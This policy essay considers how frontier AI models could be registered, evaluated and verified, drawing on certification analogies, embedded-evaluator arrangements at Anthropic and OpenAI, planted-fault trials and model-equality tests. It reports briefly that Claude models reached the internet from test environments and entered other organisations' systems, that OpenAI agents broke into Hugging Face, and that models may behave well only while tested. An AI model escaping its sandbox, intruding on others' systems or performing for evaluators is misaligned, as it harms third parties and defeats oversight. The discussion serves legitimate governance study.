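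Very few notified bodies had qualified when the new rules began, which caused bottlenecks, according to a document from the Council of the EU. There are now 51. By February 2025 they had received 28,489 applications, issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, according to the *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. Most of the rest were presumably still pending. More than half of device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, and the notified bodies have recently lost 8% of their assessment staff (RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026)).

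In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax some of the requirements. Routine audits would happen every two years, often remotely, and certificates would no longer expire after five years, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026). Notified bodies have warned of a greater risk to public health, though they also earn money from audits (Yeo, 2026, *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*). The European Parliament's health committee backed the aims of the reform on 3 December 2026 but insisted that patient safety must not suffer (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). A frontier registry could avoid the worst of these delays by accrediting enough examiners before registration becomes compulsory.

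### Website certificates: removing a gatekeeper that millions rely on

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to make sure it has reached the right site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. In general, any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any website, so an attacker only needs to find the weakest authority.

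In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and created more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used a false certificate for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion but didn't warn the browser makers, who found out weeks later and stopped trusting its certificates. The company soon went bankrupt. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, so officials had to take over the company's operations while they arranged replacements.

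Symantec was far too large for such a sudden removal. In 2017 Google's browser team concluded that Symantec had supervised its partners so badly that at least 30,000 certificates were doubtful. Symantec admitted problems with only 127. Google removed trust in two stages, in April and October 2018, starting with the oldest certificates. Meanwhile Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements. The gradual removal gave website owners about a year to change their certificates, but it left users relying on some doubtful ones for longer.

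Since 2018 Google's browser has also required new certificates to appear in public logs, whose operators can add entries but cannot change old ones without being detected. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs let the people with most to lose discover a lax authority's mistake, though they don't prevent it. A public log of classifications would likewise let Belmar's officials notice Corvia's decision on Osprey Bio without seeing Tern's confidential files.

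### Boeing: when the applicant is also the gatekeeper

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to approve parts of a design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA could not easily hire enough engineers to replace them. Air travel became much safer over the decades the FAA used this system, so delegation to industry can work.

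The FAA let Boeing employees act on its behalf, and this failed badly with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and two of its pilots misled the FAA officials who were deciding what training airlines would need. Crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A later congressional investigation found that 39% of the employees acting for the FAA who responded to a 2016 internal Boeing survey had reported possible undue pressure.

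Boeing's own staff did much of the certification work, so the company didn't have to shop for a lenient gatekeeper. A 2020 law gave the FAA more control over who may act for it and protected those employees from interference. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it gave back part of this job, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA could withdraw the delegation without permanently stopping deliveries because it could do the work itself, which a root authority that had outsourced all its expertise could not do.

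### One gatekeeper can be wrong for everyone

The 737 MAX also shows the danger of relying on a single authority. Aviation regulators elsewhere had largely accepted the FAA's approval of the aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded it within a day, the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that. If the FAA had been the only regulator able to ground aircraft, the MAX would have flown for longer.

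A single registry for frontier models would end forum shopping, but any error or favouritism would apply everywhere. If an official refused a safe model for fear of blame, the developer could not get a second opinion, and nobody could compare the refusal with another registry's decision.

Requiring approval from two independent examiners would let fewer unsafe models through. If each examiner wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe models, and their errors are independent, both will accept an unsafe model only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But if each also wrongly refuses 5% of safe models, at least one will refuse a safe model 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95^2). That refusal rate may be acceptable for models with possible biological or cyber dangers, but not for every routine update. To get the benefit, the root authority would have to choose the second examiner and make sure that the two don't run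 the same test.

### Which repairs suit frontier models?

Registrars should probably start by sharing their refusals. With a few dozen developers, they could circulate every refusal and withdrawal, with reasons, in a confidential file. They would need to identify each model by its name, hash and parent model, so that Tern could not make a trivial change and apply as if for the first time. Developers should have the right to appeal to examiners who took no part in the original decision, so that one mistaken refusal does not lead other registrars to refuse the same model.

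The root authority should also assign each developer to a registrar and collect the fees itself. This would be simple with so few applicants, and registrars could no longer win business by being lenient. Assigning developers to their home country's registrar would be even simpler, but governments may want to protect a national champion. China's local subsidies already give some officials a reason to want more registrations.

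Common minimum tests are riskier while the science of testing models is immature. If every registrar must use the same test, developers can train their models to pass it, and any problem it misses will get past all of them. It would be better to standardise the evidence that developers must provide, such as access to the model without its safety filters, and let registrars add tests of their own. The root authority could make a test compulsory once several examiners had shown that it gives consistent results.

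Error rates are useful for comparing ship registers because there are thousands of inspections. The Paris MoU does not rank a flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years. A frontier registrar might make fewer high-hazard decisions than that. Even if an independent team rechecked 30 unsafe models and found that the registrar had caught them all, the registrar's true error rate could plausibly be almost 10%. A registrar that wrongly accepted 5% of unsafe models would have a 21% chance (0.95^30) of catching all 30. Publishing the reasons for each serious disagreement would be more informative than publishing a percentage.

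For the same reason, random samples would be too small to show much about a registrar. The root authority could instead recheck every high-hazard decision and every case where a developer had tried to avoid the high-hazard class, and randomly check routine entries. The NAIC (2026) is planning something similar for credit ratings, with the most detailed checks in the riskiest areas.

Liability works better for failures to follow procedure than for wrong predictions. A court can decide whether a registrar ignored a warning or skipped a required test, but it would struggle to decide whether a careful examiner should have foreseen an ability that nobody knew how to measure. A registrar facing unlimited claims might also refuse to register any unfamiliar model.

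All of these measures depend on the power to suspend a bad registrar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls forum shopping by audited companies "opinion shopping", proposes an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But if hospitals are allowed to use only registered models, cancelling a registrar's entries along with its authority would punish customers for the registrar's mistakes. Officials would also hesitate to do this to a large registrar, so the threat wouldn't be credible.

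Insurance regulators can reject a rating without leaving a bond unrated. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026) describes a procedure that lets NAIC staff challenge a rating that differs from their own by at least three notches. If a panel of regulators agrees, insurers must use another agency's rating, or the staff's if there is none. The insurer can present its case and appeal. KBRA and the minutes in the NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) show that the power was due to start in January 2026 but came into operation later.

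If Arden's root authority had to suspend the registrar that listed Heron and Osprey, it could proceed in four steps:

1. It stops the registrar from making new entries or changing old ones, and takes control of the evidence files.
2. It keeps existing entries valid for a fixed period, marked "under review", unless there are signs that a particular model is dangerous.
3. It transfers the entries to another registrar or to its own staff, without changing any identifiers.
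4. The new registrar re-examines the entries, beginning with the most capable models and those the old registrar accepted after a refusal elsewhere.

Moving models from a suspended registrar to a new one would take weeks or months because a register of frontier models is small, whereas website owners needed about a year to replace Symantec's certificates. The hardest part would be finding a new registrar that understood the tests, so the root authority should keep some examiners of its own even if it normally delegates all the work. Suspension should not release the old registrar or the developers from earlier obligations. According to LISCR, the IMO's legal committee took the similar view in April 2026 that a flag state remains responsible for duties that arose before it removed a ship from its register.

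## Who checks frontier models, and who accredits the checkers?

Northlake could tell a registrar that Heron wouldn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the registrar would have little way to check. The registrar could ask for a report from an outside testing firm, such as the fictional Sable. But a registrar who can't test models probably can't judge whether Sable is competent to test them.

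Older industries use accreditation to check their testing firms. Assessors from an accreditation body visit the firm, read its methods, question its staff and watch them run a test. If the assessors are satisfied, the body accredits the firm. Accreditation bodies also review one another. Every few years, a team from other countries goes through a body's files and watches its assessors at work.

Sable checks Northlake, Arden's accreditation body checks Sable, and foreign reviewers check the accreditation body. These reviewers may never have tested a language model. Similar inexperience matters little when a laboratory measures lead in drinking water, because anyone can prepare a sample with a known amount of lead and see whether the laboratory finds it. There are no agreed samples of dangerous behaviour for AI models, so the reviewers could confirm that everybody had followed the procedures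 without learning whether Sable would notice a dangerous model.

### The standards for each link

Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, jointly publish rules for the bodies in this chain. The rules distinguish testing a product from auditing a company. An AI model evaluator tests what a model does, while an auditor checks a company's practices or claims against a stated requirement. Some organisations do both.

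| Standard | Whose competence it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Arden's accreditation body, when it assesses Sable |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Sable, when it measures how often Heron writes a working cyberattack |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | A firm that uses Sable's results to certify Heron |
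| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | A firm that certifies how Northlake manages its AI work |

The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, would be the most useful for frontier models. It requires a laboratory to show that its method suits the purpose, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare its performance with that of other laboratories. Accreditation covers only the tests on the laboratory's list, so a laboratory could be accredited for cyberattack tests but not for biology tests. A laboratory can't easily show that a method is valid, however, when experts still disagree about what the method measures.

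Companies can already have their management of AI certified against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes, but it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Northlake could keep its certificate after a poor but well-documented assessment of Heron's biological risks. The certificate also wouldn't change when Northlake replaced Heron with a much more capable model.

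Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under this standard. It has since reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The certifier may have made no mistake, because an auditor who looks at procedures has no reason to discover what a particular model does when it finds an open connection. Good management may still make such incidents rarer and easier to trace.

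### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The White House accord of 29 September also calls for outside evaluation, but it does not appoint a government auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company therefore negotiated its own terms.

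Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. It admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

The main evaluator at Anthropic is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models, though Clubic reports that Anthropic may share design details when a question depends on them. The six also may not share what they learn with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

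OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other assessors. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that investigates model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it works. The table compares the four assessors' terms with those at Anthropic, where SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has a smaller role.

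| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an employee | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Limited to that task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts | Two reports, with redactions |
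| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and faults in them | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

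OpenAI's terms fall well short of the September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

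The restriction on conversations seems the more damaging of the two. An evaluator with a list of documents can test the claims in them, but often needs a worried employee to point out what nobody wrote down. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. It can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

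### How much the public learns

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who controls the final text of its reports. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position.

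NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers Anthropic now has for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much wider access. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly object to a redaction, as long as they don't reveal the redacted material.

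METR showed the value of that right in a separate project, begun before the embedded programme, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped others to go faster.

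McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but when the evidence is redacted, readers can judge the conclusion only by METR's reputation. A less careful evaluator could redact just as much and publish an equally confident conclusion. Heavy redaction therefore makes accreditation more valuable, because an accreditor with security clearance could read what the public can't.

Some evidence suggests that METR does not simply agree with the companies it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May it had published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic report, the second of which accounted for changes that Anthropic planned to make. Reviews that get a risk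 report changed are useful, even if outsiders see only part of the evaluator's work.

Transluce has a tighter restriction. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. If it found something alarming in one, the full account would go only to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A registry could fix this by requiring developers to send it the unredacted report too.

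### Illinois and New York

Illinois will soon require audits that The Paypers describes as checks of safety compliance, so the auditor presumably checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own published framework. Much of this is ordinary audit work that an accountant with technical help could do, such as establishing whether Northlake ran the tests it promised and reported its incidents on time. Deciding whether those tests were the right ones takes a different kind of expert.

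A legislature can fairly easily require auditors to be independent, for instance by barring those who own shares in the developer. It is harder to require competence when there is no recognised qualification to name in the statute. A law that requires "expertise in AI safety" lets the developer decide who has it until a regulator or court objects.

New York is building its own expertise at the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT, the state office that runs the register of developers, review their safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, while Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A public centre can read published frameworks on a modest budget, but to test unreleased models it would also need computing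 power, secure premises, and either the developers' cooperation or a legal right to insist on it.

### Does anyone accredit these evaluators?

No one appears to formally accredit the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies chose them, and OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come on site. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and OpenAI has said much the same. Without such standards, an accreditation body could assess an evaluator's record-keeping but would have no agreed test of whether the evaluator was good at the job.

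The nearest substitute is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work, and will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures help readers judge one report. But Transluce applies the standard to itself, and an evaluator can have good working conditions and still do poor work.

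Anthropic has its own requirements for evaluators, including expertise, independence and freedom to publish. These are sensible, but a company that sets the entry conditions, chooses the entrants and decides who moves up a tier is accrediting its own examiners. That may be unavoidable in the first year, but it would be a poor basis for a legal requirement, because Northlake could write similar conditions and then decide that only evaluators friendly to it met them.

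### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, proposed a fuller system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident. It would license private regulators that showed they could achieve those outcomes, and every developer would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would choose their own technical methods and compete for customers. The government would monitor the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose customers fell short of those outcomes.

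This approach is attractive because officials would not have to keep up with the technology. They would only need to measure results, and a private regulator that found a cheaper or better test would gain customers. This could work for frequent harms. If Arden counted how often medical chatbots recommended a dangerous dose, it would soon know which regulator's customers had the worst record.

Judging a regulator by its results works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose Arden wants each developer's yearly chance of causing one to stay below 0.1%, but a careless regulator lets it rise to 1% for each of its twelve customers. The chance of no catastrophe in five years is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so the government would more likely than not see a perfect record and renew the licence. To catch the regulator in time, officials would have to examine its methods, which requires the expertise that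 the scheme was supposed to save them from needing.

American proposals for independent verification organisations use a voluntary version of the same idea. A state would license private bodies to verify AI developers, and developers that chose to take part would get some legal protection if someone later sued them over harm from a model. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was the first prominent bill to take this approach, but it did not become law that year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a similar bargain, in which participating developers are protected from liability when customers misuse a certified model.

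Legal protection gives developers a reason to seek verification without the penalties that Illinois-style audits need. It also makes a bad verifier more harmful. If Sable wrongly approved Heron and somebody used Heron to cause harm, the victims could find it harder to win compensation than if Sable had never reviewed it. A presumption that victims can rebut with evidence of carelessness is safer than full immunity, but they would need access to Sable's files to find that evidence.

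### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) addresses a different weakness: "independently audited" can describe almost any amount of checking. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors spend limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

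The levels describe how strong the check is, not how safe the model is. A level-four audit could find serious problems with Heron, while a harmless model might have only a level-one audit because nobody thought it needed more. A registry should therefore record the result and the level separately, along with any important redactions.

Transluce's six-week pilot looks close to the bottom of the scale. METR's team at Anthropic has broader access, but it too depends on systems that Anthropic controls and could not easily detect a determined attempt to hide something. No current arrangement comes near the top level, which would probably need equipment and legal powers that private evaluators don't have.

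### Money and people

Payment is the most obvious threat to independence. Anthropic pays Accenture and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in good relations with a leading supplier. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

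Evaluators funded by donations avoid the worst conflict of interest, but their budgets are fragile. Donations probably could not support compulsory audits of every frontier developer. If a root authority charged developers a levy, as it could charge registration fees, evaluators would have a steadier income.

A developer's interest in buying an evaluator can quickly put the evaluator in an awkward position. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, and Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an accreditor would still want to know about takeover talks and about evaluators who hope to work for the developer they are examining.

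*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of Californian AI policy, concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. Its list of contributors shows one reason this is hard. Cuéllar, who helped write the 2023 proposal for a national registry, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who argued with Ramakrishnan for regulating developers, is at OpenAI. Such job changes are common in a small field and don't make their earlier arguments wrong, but developers compete with governments and evaluators for the same people.

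METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo has six for its OpenAI project. If each of twelve frontier developers needed a permanent team of six, that would take 72 people who understand frontier models and don't work for a developer. One safeguard under discussion in October would worsen the shortage of evaluators by barring those inside one company from working at another at the same time.

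Evaluators already use AI to save labour. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated OpenAI, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left a large share of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. An accreditation body would have to assess these tools as well as the staff, and reassess them whenever the evaluator switched to a new model.

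Evaluators' security needs checking as well. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole one of its access keys for public models, and that in May attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An evaluator with unreleased models or dangerous test results is a tempting target, and it usually has far less money for security than the developer.

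### A trial with planted faults

Laboratories commonly prove their competence by testing identical samples whose contents the organiser knows. An accreditation body could do something similar with a model. Suppose Arden's takes an old copy of Kestrel and divides its behaviour into 60 areas, such as how it acts when it seems unobserved, or how it answers questions about a certain toxin. Engineers train faults into 20 of the areas and leave the other 40 alone. Where they can, they use harmless stand-ins, such as instructions for a toxin that doesn't exist.

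Sable and two other candidates, Marlow and Pell, each get a copy of the model, the list of areas and six weeks. They don't know how many faults there are. For each area they must report either a fault or no fault.

| Candidate | Faults found, out of 20 | Faults missed | False alarms, out of 40 | Correct answers, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 18 | 2 (10%) | 10 (25%) | 48 (80%) |
| Marlow | 14 | 6 (30%) | 1 (2.5%) | 53 (88%) |
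| Pell | 20 | 0 | 40 (100%) | 20 (33%) |

Marlow has the most correct answers, but it missed three times as many faults as Sable. Pell missed nothing because it reported a fault everywhere. The accreditation body has to decide how many false alarms one miss is worth. If the answer is w, the candidates' penalties are:

- Sable: 2w + 10
- Marlow: 6w + 1
- Pell: 40

With w = 5, Sable has the best (lowest) score at 20 points, compared with 31 for Marlow and 40 for Pell. Sable beats Marlow whenever w is above 2.25. But if w is above 15, Pell scores best, although its report is useless. The body therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms, perhaps 30%, however heavily it weights misses.

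Before scoring, the accreditor should investigate the false alarms, because old models have faults that nobody planted. Suppose four of Sable's ten false alarms turn out to be real faults, and all the other alarms are still judged false. There are now 24 faults, of which Sable missed two (8%). If Marlow overlooked the same four, it missed ten (42%). If every candidate except Pell overlooked a real fault, the others would still be credited with a correct answer, and Pell would be marked down for a false alarm.

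Twenty planted faults are too few to rank the firms confidently. Even if Sable and Marlow were equally good, a gap as large as 18 against 14 would occur by luck nearly a quarter of the time. The body would need roughly 60 faults to have a good chance of distinguishing a firm that misses 10% from one that misses 30%. It could spread them over several models and years, but the firm's staff might change in that time.

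### What the trial cannot measure

The score shows how well Sable finds the kinds of fault the engineers thought to plant. A real model might have a danger that nobody has imagined, or one that arose gradually in training and is harder to detect than anything the engineers could insert. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The trial could include a fault of that sort, but only one the engineers knew how to create.

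False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary work, because faults should be rarer. If 20 of 1,000 areas were faulty, Sable would raise 18 true alarms and 245 false ones at its error rates, so only 7% of its warnings would be right, compared with about 36% of Marlow's. A registry without the time and skill to sort through Sable's warnings would learn to ignore them.

An auditor's access to a model also affects what it finds. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded; the fourth, which could use the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. A firm that passed Arden's trial with full access might therefore do badly at a developer that allowed it much less. Its accreditation should specify the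 access it needs, and the firm should have to refuse work or qualify its findings when a developer doesn't provide that access.

The trial also cannot show how Sable behaves when a customer is unhappy. Sable gains by finding faults in the trial, but it might lose a contract by reporting them at Northlake. The accreditation body could learn more by reading Sable's past reports, including the drafts that developers asked it to change, and by rechecking some of its real work without warning.

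Arden could still use the trial sensibly by accrediting Sable only for the kinds of test it passed, and only for a year or so. If Sable passed on testing for cyberattacks but failed on testing for deception, a registrar could accept its finding that Heron is poor at hacking and ask another evaluator whether Heron was hiding its ability.

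## How can a registry find false entries and unregistered models?

Sable's report on Heron describes the copy that Sable tested. A registrar that accepts the report still has to find out whether Northlake's customers are getting the same model, and whether Northlake has another model that nobody has tested. Checking a register involves four questions:

- Who is the registrant? Somebody filed an entry in Northlake's name, and it may not have been Northlake.
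- Are the stated facts true? Northlake may have reported too little training compute or left out a bad test result.
- Is the running model the registered one? A hospital that pays for Heron may be getting something else.
- Is any model missing from the register? Northlake may have trained one and told nobody.

A check that is useful for one question may be useless for the others. For example, if Northlake files a hash of Heron's weights, anyone with a copy of the weights can confirm that they match the registered ones, even if every other statement in the entry is false.

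### Who filed the entry?

An official can look up Northlake in the company register and contact it at the address listed there. Digital signatures can then protect later filings. Northlake keeps a secret key and gives the registrar a matching public key. When it registers a new version of Heron, it signs the hash of the weights with the secret key. The registrar uses the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact hash. The registrar cannot tell from the signature whether a thief has copied the key or whether the rest of the entry is true.

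Companies that resell model access are harder to identify. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developer does not offer it. They found 17, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study appeared. A register that lists only developers would omit these sellers.

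### Are the stated facts true?

An official can detect some false entries because their figures are inconsistent. Suppose Northlake reported that Heron had 8 × 10^11 parameters and was trained on 4.2 × 10^13 tokens using only 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. By the European Commission's approximation (6 × parameters × tokens), the training would take about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the reported figure. This check requires only the entry, but it cannot detect false figures that are consistent with one another.

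To find false entries and unregistered models, the registrar needs records made by someone other than the developer. If Northlake rented its computers, the cloud company's bills show how many chips it used and for how long. If Northlake owns them, an inspector can ask for purchase records, electricity bills and logs of what the chips were doing. McKernon and colleagues point to a precedent in the US Federal Select Agent Program, which registers organisations that handle certain dangerous substances. Inspectors confirm what the organisations have disclosed, and officials run background checks on key people.

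An inspector could also repeat part of the training. Developers save copies of the unfinished model during a long run. The inspector would take one copy, train it on the stated data with the stated code, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector would need a computer that both sides trust and access to some of Northlake's most valuable secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, still lists reliable checks on the data and code as an unsolved problem.

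Test results are easier to check because another evaluator can repeat the test, provided that the entry shows exactly which version the developer tested.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between the answers of two models. But a different version had earned that score. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

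LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LMArena (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

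Meta partly disclosed the difference in its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the score to "an experimental chat version". Many readers would still have assumed that the score belonged to the model they could download. If a register attached every test result to one version and its hash, the experimental version would need its own entry, and anyone could see that its hash did not match that of the published file.

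### Is the running model the registered one?

Cloudmere can compare the hash of its copy of Osprey with the one in the register to check whether the copy has been altered. It cannot tell from the hashes how dangerous Osprey is, or whether an edit was harmless or dangerous. Cloudmere's customers cannot make this comparison because they only send questions and receive answers.

Secure hardware could provide some of the missing evidence. Manufacturers put a secret key in some chips. When Cloudmere loads Osprey, the chip computes a hash of the software and the model and signs it with this key. A customer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and look up the hash in the register. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of attestation a promising way to prove which model is running, but hosts would have to install suitable machines.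 Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and each signed statement covers only the machine that produced it.

A host could in principle avoid that reliance on a manufacturer by attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. This proves mathematically that a particular model produced the answer, without revealing the weights. The method is far too slow at present. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that add up to about 41 days for a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

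### Comparing answers

Without attested hardware, an outsider has to judge a hosted model by its outputs. Asking the model to identify itself is not enough. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually give their family and developer but not their size, and that the host could change the name they gave with an instruction.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether a host is serving the same model as a trusted copy. An auditor sends each of 25 prompts about ten times to both the host and the trusted copy. Because answers to the same prompt normally vary, the auditor measures how often two of them have the same token in the same position. The score is the average agreement among the host's answers, plus the average among the trusted copy's answers, minus twice the average between the two groups. If these averages were 0.30, 0.32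 and 0.24, the score would be 0.30 + 0.32 − 0.48 = 0.14. Two groups from the same model should score about zero. To see how high a score chance alone could produce, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate the score each time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed as much as a completely different model would. The test could not identify the cause, but a host might have compressed the model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

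Later tests use simpler questions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks for obscure numerical facts at the edge of what a model knows. The useful questions are those to which one model repeatedly gives the same answer, often a wrong one that other models don't share. Fang, Feng and colleagues found 681 of these for Claude Opus 4.6. Common facts don't distinguish models because most models know them, and the most obscure facts don't work because a model guesses differently each time.

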